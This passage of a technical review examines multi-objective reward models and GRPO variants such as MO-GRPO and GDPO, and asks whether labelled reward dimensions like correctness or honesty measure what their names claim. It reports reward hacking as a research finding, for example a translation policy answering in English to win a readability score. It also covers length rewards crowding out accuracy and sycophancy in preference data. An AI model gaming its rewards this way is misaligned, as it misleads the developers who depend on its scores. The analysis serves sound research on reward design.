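*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed that when rewards are summed, the one that varies most dominates training. For uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is σᵢ/σ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total's is √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second reward, even if most of that reward's variation is noise.

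MO-GRPO normalises each reward within the group before adding:

A = Σ (rᵢ − mean of rᵢ) / (standard deviation of rᵢ).

Both correlations are then 1/√2, or about 0.71. Multiplying a reward by ten no longer changes anything.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe another loss of information at NVIDIA. Suppose there are two pass-or-fail rewards and two answers to a prompt. One answer fails both tests, and the other passes either one or both:

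| Totals of the two answers | Advantages, rewards added first | Advantages, each reward normalised first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −0.71 and +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and +0.71 | −1.41 and +1.41 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them gives the same advantages in both cases, because the standard deviation doubles along with the gap. GDPO uses the same per-reward normalisation as MO-GRPO, with optional weights on the normalised rewards. It then normalises the sums across the whole training batch, so that using more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

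Liu and colleagues also claim that GDPO gives non-zero advantages when three answers each have a total of 1 but earn it on different rewards, such as (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. This is wrong when the two rewards have equal weights. The first reward normalises to (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and the second to (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), so the sum is zero for every answer.

### Results in translation

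Ichihara and colleagues trained small models to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The results for Llama 3.2 3B show clear reward hacking. GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the untrained model, so a 50% win rate is a tie.

| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
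| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalises difficult Japanese words, and the GRPO policy learned to avoid them by writing its translations in English. One of these had a readability score of 0.99. In a similar experiment with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with MO-GRPO.

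Normalisation reduced the influence of the faulty score but didn't correct it. When the researchers added a large penalty for output in the wrong language, GRPO's rate of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2% and its win rate rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Repairing the score therefore worked about as well as normalising it, but required someone to identify the fault first.

MO-GRPO did less well at following general instructions, where the rewards were a preference score and closeness to a reference length. GRPO raised Llama's preference score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO left them almost unchanged, at 5.28 and 0.42. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but a user who cares more about quality than length might prefer GRPO's result. The researchers acknowledge that equal weights don't suit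 every case and that they had no human evaluators.

### What normalisation does to a user's weights

Normalising within a group can make a trivial difference count as much as a large one. Suppose a user chooses DPA's direction ⟨0.71, −0.71⟩, and the policy samples two answers:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Verbosity | Weighted sum of raw scores | Weighted sum of normalised scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
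| First | 50 | 40 | 7.1 | 0 |
| Second | 70 | 41 | 20.6 | 0 |

Suppose helpfulness and brevity have equal weight, and one of two answers is 20 points more helpful but one point more verbose. That answer should win easily. If each score is normalised within the pair, however, the two differences become the same size and cancel, so the policy learns nothing from the pair. Exact cancellation is rare in larger groups, but a narrow spread on one score still counts as much as a wide spread on another. The same preference direction would therefore represent a different trade-off in each group of answers. DPA avoids this problem by ranking answers by the weighted sum of their raw scores.

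A fixed scale could balance the rewards without this side effect. Ichihara and colleagues tried one by estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on an older set of translations. It worked almost as well as MO-GRPO and showed no reward hacking. But they warn that these statistics differ between kinds of text, which can make training unstable.

### Rewards that are easy to earn

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool use, mathematics and programming. In the tool-use test, a 1.5B model had to choose the right software function and follow a set format. GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and used the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. GRPO without division by the standard deviation never produced the correct format, possibly because correctness scores ranged from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1.

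In the mathematics test, answers earned one reward for being correct and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the results of a 7B model on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. In the last two rows, an answer could earn the length reward only if it was correct.

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
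| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the ordinary length reward, both methods made answers much shorter and less accurate, though GDPO lost less accuracy. Keeping an answer short is easier than solving the problem, so in a similar run with a 1.5B model, both policies earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell.

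Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 did little to prevent this. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Changing the weight had more predictable effects with the conditional reward, which, like Llama 2's safety threshold, prevents a high score on one objective from making up for a low score on another. This matters for user control because brevity is easy to achieve, and a policy might shorten its answers almost as much under a small weight as under a large one.

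GDPO's advantage was smaller on programming tasks with three rewards. On problems from Codeforces, a competition website, models trained with the two methods passed about the same share of tests (69.4% for GDPO and 69.5% for GRPO). The GDPO model produced fewer overlong answers (13.6% against 16.9%) and fewer programs that crashed or failed to compile (1.8% against 2.5%). Other researchers have since adopted GDPO. For example, *APE* (2026) uses it for rewriting image-generation prompts, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses it to train a model that searches for information.

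### Errors that no weighting can fix

Wang and colleagues acknowledge the risk that the reward model fails to recognise harmful content. Such content would enter a DPA policy through the selection step. Suppose 5% of a policy's answers to a medical question contain dangerous advice, and the reward model gives these answers the highest helpfulness scores. A batch of 16 answers then has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) of containing at least one. If it does, DPA would keep a dangerous answer as the best of the batch and train the next policy on it.

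Normalising the scores wouldn't help, because they don't reflect the danger. A user also couldn't avoid the dangerous answers by choosing another direction between helpfulness and brevity if those answers were no longer than the rest. Adding a harmlessness score would help only if the dangerous advice scored lower on it.

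## Whether labelled dimensions measure what their names say

An output trained on "harmlessness" ratings won't necessarily give dangerous answers lower scores. The raters may also have responded to something else, and the model may have learned an easier way to predict their ratings.

### Three tests for a name

Suppose a developer calls one output of a reward model "correctness". To earn the name, it should pass three tests:

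- Prediction: on new answers, the score agrees with people's ratings of correctness.
- Separation: it agrees with those ratings better than with ratings of other attributes.
- Editing: it changes when someone changes only the answer's correctness, and stays the same when someone changes only another quality.

Psychologists use the first two to check questionnaires, under the names convergent and discriminant validity.

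A model's scores can predict ratings much better for some dimensions than for others. In *Refining Multidimensional Video Reward Models via Disentangled Influence Functions* (Wang, Xie and Nakayama, 2026), a model that scores generated videos has a rank correlation of 0.81 with the test ratings for visual quality, but only 0.51 for how well the video matches the request. The quality of the training ratings also seems to vary by dimension, as examples that look unreliable for visual quality often look fine for the amount of motion.

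Passing the prediction test is weak evidence that a score measures what its name says when the ratings for different attributes are strongly correlated. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.80 with HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings and contains no information about correctness beyond what those ratings contain. The helpfulness ratings have a correlation of 0.94 with the correctness ratings, so the score's correlation with correctness would be 0.80 × 0.94 = 0.75. A developer who named the score "correctness" and ran only the prediction test would think it measured correctness.

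Editing is the most direct test. For four of HelpSteer's attributes, it might look like this:

| Edit to the answer | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make one fact false | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Shuffle the sentences | Same | Falls | Same | Same |
| Replace plain words with technical ones | Same | Same | Rises | Same |
| Say everything twice | Same | Same | Same | Rises |

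Helpfulness is missing because most of these edits should affect it. A false answer is less helpful, for example, so its helpfulness score should fall. Some qualities are also hard to change alone. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example of completeness and conciseness, since a complete answer usually needs some elaboration. They argue that developers should collect data by deliberately varying such features, because some combinations are rare in preferences gathered from ordinary use.

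### How far the ratings overlap

The table shows how strongly each attribute's ratings correlate with helpfulness ratings in NVIDIA's two datasets. The last column shows how closely HelpSteer2's raters agreed on each attribute, measured by weighted kappa.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Rater agreement, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
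| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Correctness and coherence are judgements of quality, and they overlap with helpfulness much more than do complexity and verbosity, which mainly describe the answer. Raters of OpenAssistant's conversations also distinguished some attributes from overall quality, which had a correlation of 0.34 with creativity and −0.10 with humour.

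Coherence overlaps less in HelpSteer2 than in HelpSteer, probably because its average score rose to 3.64 out of 4. Wang and colleagues point out that when nearly every answer is coherent, coherence can't explain much of the difference between good and bad ones.

Wang and colleagues used linear regression to predict helpfulness from the other four attributes in the original HelpSteer. Together, the four explain 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and each makes a statistically significant contribution. But correctness alone explains 72.7%, the square of its 0.8525 correlation with helpfulness, so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,000 rated answers, even a tiny contribution can be statistically significant. Coherence has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness but adds almost nothing to the prediction once correctness is known.

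GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback overlap too. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report a correlation of 0.63 between truthfulness and instruction-following. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (2024) describes a method that infers what a simulated user cares about from a few choices based on UltraFeedback's ratings of helpfulness, honesty or truthfulness. With ten choices, the method matched reward models trained for each aspect, but honesty and truthfulness were hard to tell apart, perhaps because they mean nearly the same thing.

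Ratings of different attributes can be correlated without being wrong. Zhang and colleagues assume that better answers tend to be better in several ways at once, and a stronger language model will usually produce answers that are both more accurate and clearer. The attributes' definitions can also overlap. In HelpSteer, missing content lowers an answer's correctness rating and also makes the answer less helpful. Both causes leave fewer examples that show how the attributes differ.

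### The halo effect

A third cause of overlap is the halo effect, in which raters who like an answer mark it up on everything. A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose correctness and coherence are unrelated, and each rating is the true quality plus a bonus for how much the rater likes the answer. If the bonus is the same for both attributes and has half the variance of each true quality, the two ratings have a correlation of

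0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.33.

In HelpSteer, one contractor rated all five attributes of an answer, so there was plenty of opportunity for a halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences every rating. The HelpSteer2 ratings may also share errors. If two sets of ratings are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the correlation between them can't exceed their reliability, which is the share of their variance that isn't error. Using rater agreement, measured by kappa, as a rough estimate of reliability gives a limit of about 0.79 for single ratings and 0.92 for averages of three. The correlation between helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, above both limits. This is only suggestive, because kappa isn't exactly a measure of reliability. Any shared errors also may not come from a halo effect, since a rater who overlooks a false statement will rate the answer too high on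 both attributes.

A halo's effect on a reward model depends on its source. If one rater gave higher scores because of a good mood, nothing in the text predicts the increase, so it acts as noise and more ratings will average it out. But if most raters give higher scores to confident answers, every output trained on their ratings will learn to reward confidence, and adding more raters with the same preference won't help.

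Machine raters can show a halo effect too. Cui and colleagues split the assessment into four aspects with separate scoring guides to make each judgement less ambiguous, which should reduce the effect. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) collected AI feedback separately for several principles. Some of the resulting judgements were still fairly strongly correlated, although sycophancy correlated only weakly with the rest.

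When the researchers fitted weights to predict overall preferences, sycophancy was also the only principle with a negative weight, because the preferred answers were more sycophantic than the rejected ones. The separate scores exposed this fault in the preference data. If the sycophancy score itself is sound, a developer could correct the fault without new data by setting that weight to zero or making it positive.

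### Length as a shared influence

The best-known bonus that a model can predict from the text is the one for length. The ArmoRM paper cites a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues on the resulting verbosity bias.

In newer human ratings, an answer's character count correlates only weakly with its helpfulness, at 0.20 in HelpSteer and 0.08 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 can learn that verbosity contributes little to helpfulness. They also argue that predicting verbosity explicitly helps a model separate it from quality.

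ArmoRM is a counterexample to that second argument. It has a verbosity output, but Wang and colleagues still had to correct the other outputs, most of which were highly correlated with it. Because they fitted each output separately on frozen features, the helpfulness output reproduces any preference for length in its ratings, whether or not the model also has a verbosity output. If they had also trained the backbone, a verbosity loss might have produced features that separate length from quality better, but the helpfulness output would still have been trained to match the same ratings.

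The size and even the sign of the correlation between helpfulness and verbosity scores depend on which answers are scored. In *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, Tsoi and Dönmez (2026) used ArmoRM to score 400 answers from a fine-tuned Llama 2 7B model and found a correlation of −0.16.

### What ArmoRM's outputs share

Tsoi and Dönmez wanted to predict which pairs of objectives a policy can improve together, but their measurements also show how distinct ArmoRM's outputs are. For each attribute, they counted how often its ratings and the helpfulness ratings favour different answers to the same prompt, leaving out ties. They then generated one answer to each of 400 prompts and measured the correlation between ArmoRM's scores. The first four rows use HelpSteer's attributes and the last three use UltraFeedback's.

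| Attribute compared with helpfulness | Pairs in which the ratings disagree | Correlation of ArmoRM's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 22.6% | −0.16 |
| Honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 |
| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 |
| Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 |

Correctness is barely distinct from helpfulness here. Their correlation is 0.981, so helpfulness predicts 96% of the variance in correctness, which leaves 4% for anything specific to correctness. Setting separate weights for the two would give a user almost no extra control. Verbosity is much more distinct, which suits DPA, though DPA's helpfulness score is an average of UltraFeedback's four overlapping scores.

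In the UltraFeedback rows, GPT-4's ratings of honesty and helpfulness disagree nearly as often as human ratings of complexity and helpfulness, but ArmoRM's scores for honesty and helpfulness still have a correlation of 0.85. The model may be merging qualities that GPT-4 distinguished. But the correlation is computed across answers to different prompts, so it could also be high because an easy prompt can raise every score. The disagreement rate avoids this problem by comparing answers to the same prompt.

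A reward model's predictions also tend to be more correlated than the ratings it was trained on. Suppose two ratings measure the same quality, and each adds independent random error with the same variance as the quality. The ratings would have a correlation of 0.5. A perfect model would predict only the shared quality for both, so its two outputs would have a correlation of 1. A well-trained model can therefore have highly correlated outputs, but those outputs offer fewer separate controls than their names imply.

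Tsoi and Dönmez then trained policies on pairs of objectives with MODPO. On HelpSteer, helpfulness and correctness both improved at every weighting they tried. At a helpfulness weight of 0.1, helpfulness rose from 0.62 to 0.70 and correctness from 0.64 to 0.71. They conclude that the two objectives reinforce each other. But they scored the answers with ArmoRM, whose scores for helpfulness and correctness are nearly the same, so improving one was almost bound to improve the other. A separate fact-check of the answers would have been a stronger test.

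On UltraFeedback, the high correlations didn't lead to joint improvement. Honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness scores all fell below the starting model's at every weighting. The policies had begun to write very long, repetitive answers, up to about 970 words on average, and over 95% of the answers from some policies repeated a four-word sequence. When Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again with settings that discourage repetition, the UltraFeedback answers became 59% shorter and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15 on ArmoRM's 0-to-1 scale. HelpSteer's answers became 49% shorter, but their scores barely changed.

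This is a rough version of the edit test, and it raises doubts about the truthfulness score because repeating a true sentence doesn't make it false. But the new settings also changed the wording and content, so the new answers may have been more truthful. Tsoi and Dönmez acknowledge that they can't tell these explanations apart without another judge.

### Learning from correlated ratings

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested directly what correlated qualities do to a reward model. They used UltraFeedback's ratings to simulate a user who prefers the answer with the higher value of

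¼ × truthfulness + ¾ × instruction-following.

They trained scalar reward models on this user's choices, without the ratings, and varied the correlation between the two qualities in the training data. They then tested how well each model predicted choices on new answers, both with the same correlation as in training and with a negative one.

| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
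|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The middle column hardly changes, so an ordinary test on similar data would not reveal the problem. The models trained on correlated data do much worse when instruction-following and truthfulness diverge. UltraFeedback's correlation of 0.63 is close to that in the third row. Correlation accounts for only part of the drop, since accuracy falls by almost five points even when the training data has none.

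Rating each quality separately should help, because the reward model no longer has to infer two qualities from one choice. But it can still learn the difference between them only from answers that are good on one and bad on the other, and these are rare in the training data. Their rarity matters more when a policy is optimised against the reward model, because the policy may produce many such answers, for example ones that follow instructions perfectly but give false information.

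A related problem arises when people judge different attributes on different prompts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied it with Anthropic's dataset, where helpfulness labels come mostly with ordinary requests and harmlessness labels with attempts to provoke a harmful answer. Extra labels from Siththaranjan and colleagues let them test each criterion on both kinds of prompt. When they trained models on only one kind of prompt per criterion, every model scored below 55% on the other kind, where guessing gives 50%.

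Accuracy improved as the prompts became more mixed. With some mixing, a shared backbone with two heads did better than a model that received the criterion as an extra input. Penalising features that reveal which criterion the labeller was using also improved accuracy. DPA's reward model similarly learned verbosity and honesty from datasets with different prompts, though the difference is probably smaller because both datasets consist mainly of ordinary requests.

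### Inside ArmoRM

Researchers can also look for separate mechanisms behind the scores. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf compared ArmoRM with a reward model from Skywork that gives a single score. Both use 8B Llama models with 32 layers, and each layer has two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block. Every component adds a vector to a running total, which becomes the features that the head reads. Leaving aside a constant and the final normalisation, the score is

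r = wᵀ(c₀ + c₁ + … + c₆₄),

where w is the head's column of weights, c₀ is the input's starting vector and the others are the 64 components' contributions. The attribution of component i is wᵀcᵢ, the amount it adds to the score.

Nadaf used about 695 pairs of answers from RewardBench, divided into groups for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. For each group, he listed the ten components with the largest attributions. The overlap of two lists is the number of components on both, divided by the number on at least one.

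| Measure | ArmoRM | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of the top ten components | 0.43 to 0.67 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| Cosine between two qualities' directions | 0.341 to 0.954 | 0.534 to 0.917 |
| Rank correlation of attribution and causal effect | −0.027 | −0.256 |

An overlap of 0.43 means that two top-ten lists share six components, and 0.82 means that they share nine. So ArmoRM's qualities share six to eight of their top ten components, while Skywork's share nine or all ten. The cosines measure how similar two qualities' directions are in the model's features, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. ArmoRM has both the least similar pair, about 70° apart, and the most similar, about 17° apart.

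Nadaf attributes the lower overlap to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. That explanation is doubtful, because ArmoRM's frozen backbone was never trained on the attributes. The backbone's components behave as they did in the scalar reward model it came from, and only the weights w are new. If the cosines come from the backbone's activations, as they do in the library's standard method, ArmoRM's head can't have affected them. Running the same analysis on the scalar model would show how much the head contributes.

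The qualities are also not ArmoRM's own. "Correctness" here means a group of RewardBench pairs, and different groups contain different kinds of prompts, which could involve different components. By default, the library sets w to the average of all 19 output columns. This average leaves out the gate and the verbosity correction, so it isn't the reward that ArmoRM gives to any particular prompt. The library can also return the 19 columns separately, so one could compare, for example, the honesty and truthfulness columns. One would still need to compare their scores on real answers, because even perpendicular columns can give correlated scores if the features they use tend to rise together.

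The main reason for caution, shown in the table's last row, is that the components with the largest attributions generally did not have the largest causal effects in either model. Nadaf measured a component's causal effect by replacing its output on the better answer with its output on the worse one and recording the change in the reward. For Skywork on a helpfulness pair, the last layer's feed-forward block had the largest attribution (5.6), but replacing the output of the first layer's block changed the reward most (by 30.3). Changing the first layer disrupts every layer after it. Two qualities with different top-ten lists could therefore still depend on the same earlier computation.

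Nadaf also tried to find directions for six concepts and measured how closely each one aligned with higher reward. In Skywork, all six had similar positive alignments, between 0.25 and 0.34, even though they include confidence and hedging, which should be nearly opposite. The result for confidence also conflicts with another of his tests, in which Skywork penalised confident wording. The results for verbosity and length conflict in the same way. The directions may share a general component for "better answer", or the tests may be too small. Either way, a concept direction needs the same checks as a labelled score.

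The evidence is thin. It comes from a single-author preprint whose causal tests use one pair of answers per quality and whose bias tests use at most three. The library makes better experiments possible, but these results don't establish that ArmoRM computes its qualities separately.

### Mixed values in the backbone

Different qualities may already overlap in the backbone language model. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models keep moral, grammatical and economic value apart. They wrote 17 sentences about good and bad deeds and made four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of morality and grammar for these 68 sentences were nearly uncorrelated (0.05).

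Several open models let morality affect their grammar ratings. The correlation between the two was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave the grammatical sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects, even though that sentence contained a small error. The models' moral ratings hardly depended on grammar.

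To test ratings of economic value, the researchers put a cheap or expensive object in the background of each deed. Qwen's ratings had a correlation of 0.73 with how moral the deed was and only 0.30 with the object's price. Some smaller closed models made this mistake too, including GPT-5.4 nano (0.46), although it rated grammar almost as people did. Not every open model mixed morality with grammar. Qwen3 32B's grammar ratings had a correlation of just 0.04 with people's moral ratings.

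Cho and colleagues considered whether the models were only reacting to unusual text, since both immoral and ungrammatical sentences are rare. When they used versions that were equally predictable to the model, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40. They also found a direction for morality in the model's activations and reversed each activation's component along it. Ratings of grammar and economic value became more accurate at some layers, which indicates that moral information had been interfering with them. The correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55.

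These experiments asked language models for ratings and didn't test reward models. They also didn't include Llama 3, ArmoRM's backbone, or Mistral-7B, DPA's backbone. A reward head wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake. If morality and grammar have overlapping but different directions in the features, a linear head can score grammar using only the part of its direction that is perpendicular to morality's. To learn this, the head needs ratings of well-written immoral sentences and badly written moral ones, and ordinary datasets may contain few of either.

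The method would transfer easily to reward models. Someone could write a set of answers, vary one attribute at a time as Cho and colleagues varied grammar, and record all of ArmoRM's scores. People would also have to rate the edited answers, to check that each edit changed only the intended attribute. If the honesty score fell when only the spelling got worse, the cause could be the ratings, the backbone or both. Cho and colleagues found the same mixing of attributes in base models, before any training on human preferences, so cleaner ratings alone might not remove it.

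## Dimensions learned without labels and what they represent

Attribute ratings are expensive, so researchers have tried to recover separate dimensions from plain comparisons, in which people apply many criteria at once. Someone then has to name each dimension and may name it incorrectly.

### Principal components

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, start from the features f that a backbone computes for each answer. For every comparison, they take the difference

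z = f(x, chosen) − f(x, rejected).

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction w becomes a reward head that scores an answer as wᵀf(x, y). Luo and colleagues call the result Decomposed Reward Models (DRMs). The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so they use 50 components and their negatives, which makes 100 heads.

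To fit a new user, they measure each head's Bradley–Terry loss Lᵢ on a few of the user's choices and give the head a weight of

kᵢ = e^(−Lᵢ) / Σ e^(−Lⱼ).

A component unrelated to the user's choices has about the same loss with either sign, so it and its negative get similar weights and cancel out. The remaining components help predict what the user picks.

The team extracted the components from about 550,000 comparisons and tested the heads on Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR), a benchmark in which the better answer depends on a stated criterion. With a 2B Gemma reward model as the backbone, head 9 picked the right answer in 96.4% of the humour pairs, compared with 69.0% for a single head trained on the same data. Head 9 also tied for first place on user-friendliness, with 79.8% compared with the single head's 50.6%.

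These figures are biased in head 9's favor, because the researchers picked it as the best of 100 heads on the same pairs they used to report its accuracy. With about 80 pairs, the accuracy of a head that guesses at random has a standard deviation of √(0.25/80), or about 5.6 percentage points. The best of 100 independent guessing heads would score about 2.5 standard deviations above 50%, or roughly 64%, so luck in selection can't explain head 9's 96.4%.

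Guessing is an easy standard to beat, though. If the humour pairs all contrast a funny answer with a serious one, then for any direction sensitive to jokes, either it or its negative will get nearly all of them right, and both are included. Luo and colleagues ran a better check in a second experiment, where they fitted the weights on five choices per attribute, once with the principal components and once with 100 random directions. The table gives the better of two kinds of random direction.

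| Heads on the Gemma backbone | Humour | User-friendliness | Average of five attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trained head | 69.0% | 50.6% | 71.4% |
| 100 random directions, weighted | 90.7% | 71.3% | 84.8% |
| Principal components, weighted | 97.5% | 78.9% | 90.0% |

Random directions account for about 70% of the average gain over the single head, but only about a third on a Llama-3 8B backbone. The principal components are better in both cases, but much of the benefit comes from having many different heads and weighting them using a few of the user's own choices.

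PCA also makes very little use of people's preferences. It works from the covariance matrix of the differences z, which is the average of zzᵀ after subtracting the mean from z. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers turns z into −z and leaves zzᵀ unchanged, so the labels matter only through the mean. The components therefore describe how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, and would look much the same if people had chosen differently.

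Luo and colleagues offer a derivation that links PCA to preference training, but it doesn't work. They approximate 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct for small t, assume that the differences average zero, and arrive at

Σw = (2λ/c)w,

where Σ is the covariance matrix and λ is a positive penalty on the size of w. This is the equation for a principal component, with 2λ/c as the variance along it. But c is −¼, and a variance can't be negative, so the only solution is w = 0. The method has to be judged on its results.

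The components are perpendicular, and it is tempting to read them as separate human values. Suppose that answers differ in humour and friendliness, that each has its own axis in the features with a variance of 1, and that the two differences have a correlation of 0.6. PCA then finds these components:

| Component | Variance | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| (humour + friendliness) / √2 | 1.6 | Funnier and friendlier |
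| (humour − friendliness) / √2 | 0.4 | Funnier but less friendly |

The two components are perpendicular and uncorrelated, but neither represents humour. Real qualities tend to be correlated, so a method that produces only uncorrelated dimensions will usually mix them. This may be why head 9 scores highest on both humour and user-friendliness. It could be measuring casual tone, which helps with both. Luo and colleagues say they did not examine the heads individually, so "humour" is only the name of a benchmark category on which head 9 does well.

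### Mixtures of experts

A mixture of experts learns its dimensions together with a gate. The architecture resembles ArmoRM's, but here no ratings tell the heads what to score. In MiCRo, which Shen and colleagues introduced in 2025, the loss for each comparison is

−log Σ gₖ σ(Δₖ),

where gₖ is the weight of expert k and Δₖ is the expert's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and they give the human choice probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. The first expert supplies 0.45 of the total probability of 0.6, or 75%, so training shifts the gate towards it on similar prompts. Over time, the experts could specialise.

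Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, checked whether they do. This team, which is not the one behind DPA and ArmoRM, audits the experts with three tests:

- Coherence: the prompts on which the gate favours an expert have something recognisable in common.
- Correspondence: the expert judges those prompts better than other experts do, and changing its weight has the expected effect.
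- Composability: new weights for the same experts can represent preferences that the model never saw in training.

Ordinary mixtures mostly fail, with gates that spread the weight almost evenly and experts that behave much alike. The team therefore trained a "sparse" mixture with three extra terms in the loss. The first pushes the gate to concentrate on few experts for each prompt. The second pushes it to use all the experts about equally over a batch, since it could otherwise send every prompt to the same one. The third penalises correlation between the experts' score differences Δₖ.

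The first experiment used questions and replies from Reddit, which the researchers sorted into academic, professional, cooking and fiction. The models had five experts and were not given these categories. To measure purity, the researchers labelled each expert with its most common category and calculated the share of its 50 highest-weighted test prompts that belonged to that category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on its own category minus the average accuracy of all the experts on that category.

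| Model | Accuracy | Purity | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 70.7% | – | – |
| Ordinary mixture | 72.9% | 60.8% | −0.4 points |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 50.3% | 0.2 points |
| Sparse mixture | 70.2% | 84.8% | 5.6 points |

The sparse mixture also found all four categories in every run, but its accuracy was 2.7 points lower than the ordinary mixture's. Most of the drop came on academic and professional questions, where the gate often gave the most weight to an expert other than the best one.

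Purity is a weak measure by itself. It reached 92% in one of the team's test runs with other settings, even though the gate sent nearly every prompt to the same expert. The other experts had clean lists of top prompts but almost no influence on the reward. Purity also varies a lot between runs. The ordinary mixture averages 60.8% over three runs, but one run with no extra terms reached 74.4%.

The labels can mislead too. In one sparse run, which reported every expert's accuracy on every category, the "fiction" expert was the most accurate on academic and professional questions as well as on fiction. Its label describes where the gate relied on it most, relative to other prompts, so it doesn't show that this expert was the best general judge.

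### Experts as levers

To test cause and effect, Wang and colleagues trained mixtures of ten experts on RPR with the desired attribute written into each prompt. They then removed the attribute from the prompt and tried to restore its effect by raising the gate's weight on the expert most associated with that attribute, in steps from 0.25 to 1.

With the full weight on that expert, the sparse mixture corrected more than 60% of the choices it had got wrong without the expert. Averaged over the steps, it corrected 4.2 percentage points more than the strongest baseline, and it made few correct choices wrong. However, raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so only part of the effect comes from identifying the right expert, and the rest comes from having experts that disagree. The test covered 17 attributes with ten experts, so some attributes had to share an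 expert, and changing one would also change the other.

In the composability test, the researchers trained 20 experts on 36,000 comparisons from preference-700K, a large general dataset. They then froze the experts and adjusted only the gate, using 50 choices for each of seven RPR attributes. They repeated the test with experts trained on votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. HyRe, in the last row of the table, is an ensemble of 20 reward models whose weights adapt similarly.

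| Model | Trained on preference-700K, before and after | Trained on LMArena, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse mixture | 46.3% → 72.1% | 57.4% → 79.2% |
| Ordinary mixture | 43.9% → 53.5% | 62.3% → 78.7% |
| HyRe | 43.5% → 49.5% | 63.0% → 80.0% |

On preference-700K, the sparse mixture gained 25.8 points and the ordinary one gained 9.6. This is probably because new weights can change the model's choice only if the experts disagree, and the ordinary mixture's experts mostly agree. In the Reddit experiment, their score differences had an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 in the sparse mixture. ArmoRM, whose scores overlap heavily, gained only 0.6 points in the same test.

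On LMArena, the sparse mixture still gained the most, but it started lower and finished level with the others. The large advantage may therefore depend on training data whose general preference conflicts with the attributes. The advantage persisted with a different backbone on preference-700K, where the sparse mixture finished at 80.2% and the ordinary one at 65.9%.

### Domains instead of values

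To name the 20 experts, a language model read the 20 prompts with the highest weight for each expert and described what they had in common. These are some of the names:

- "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem"
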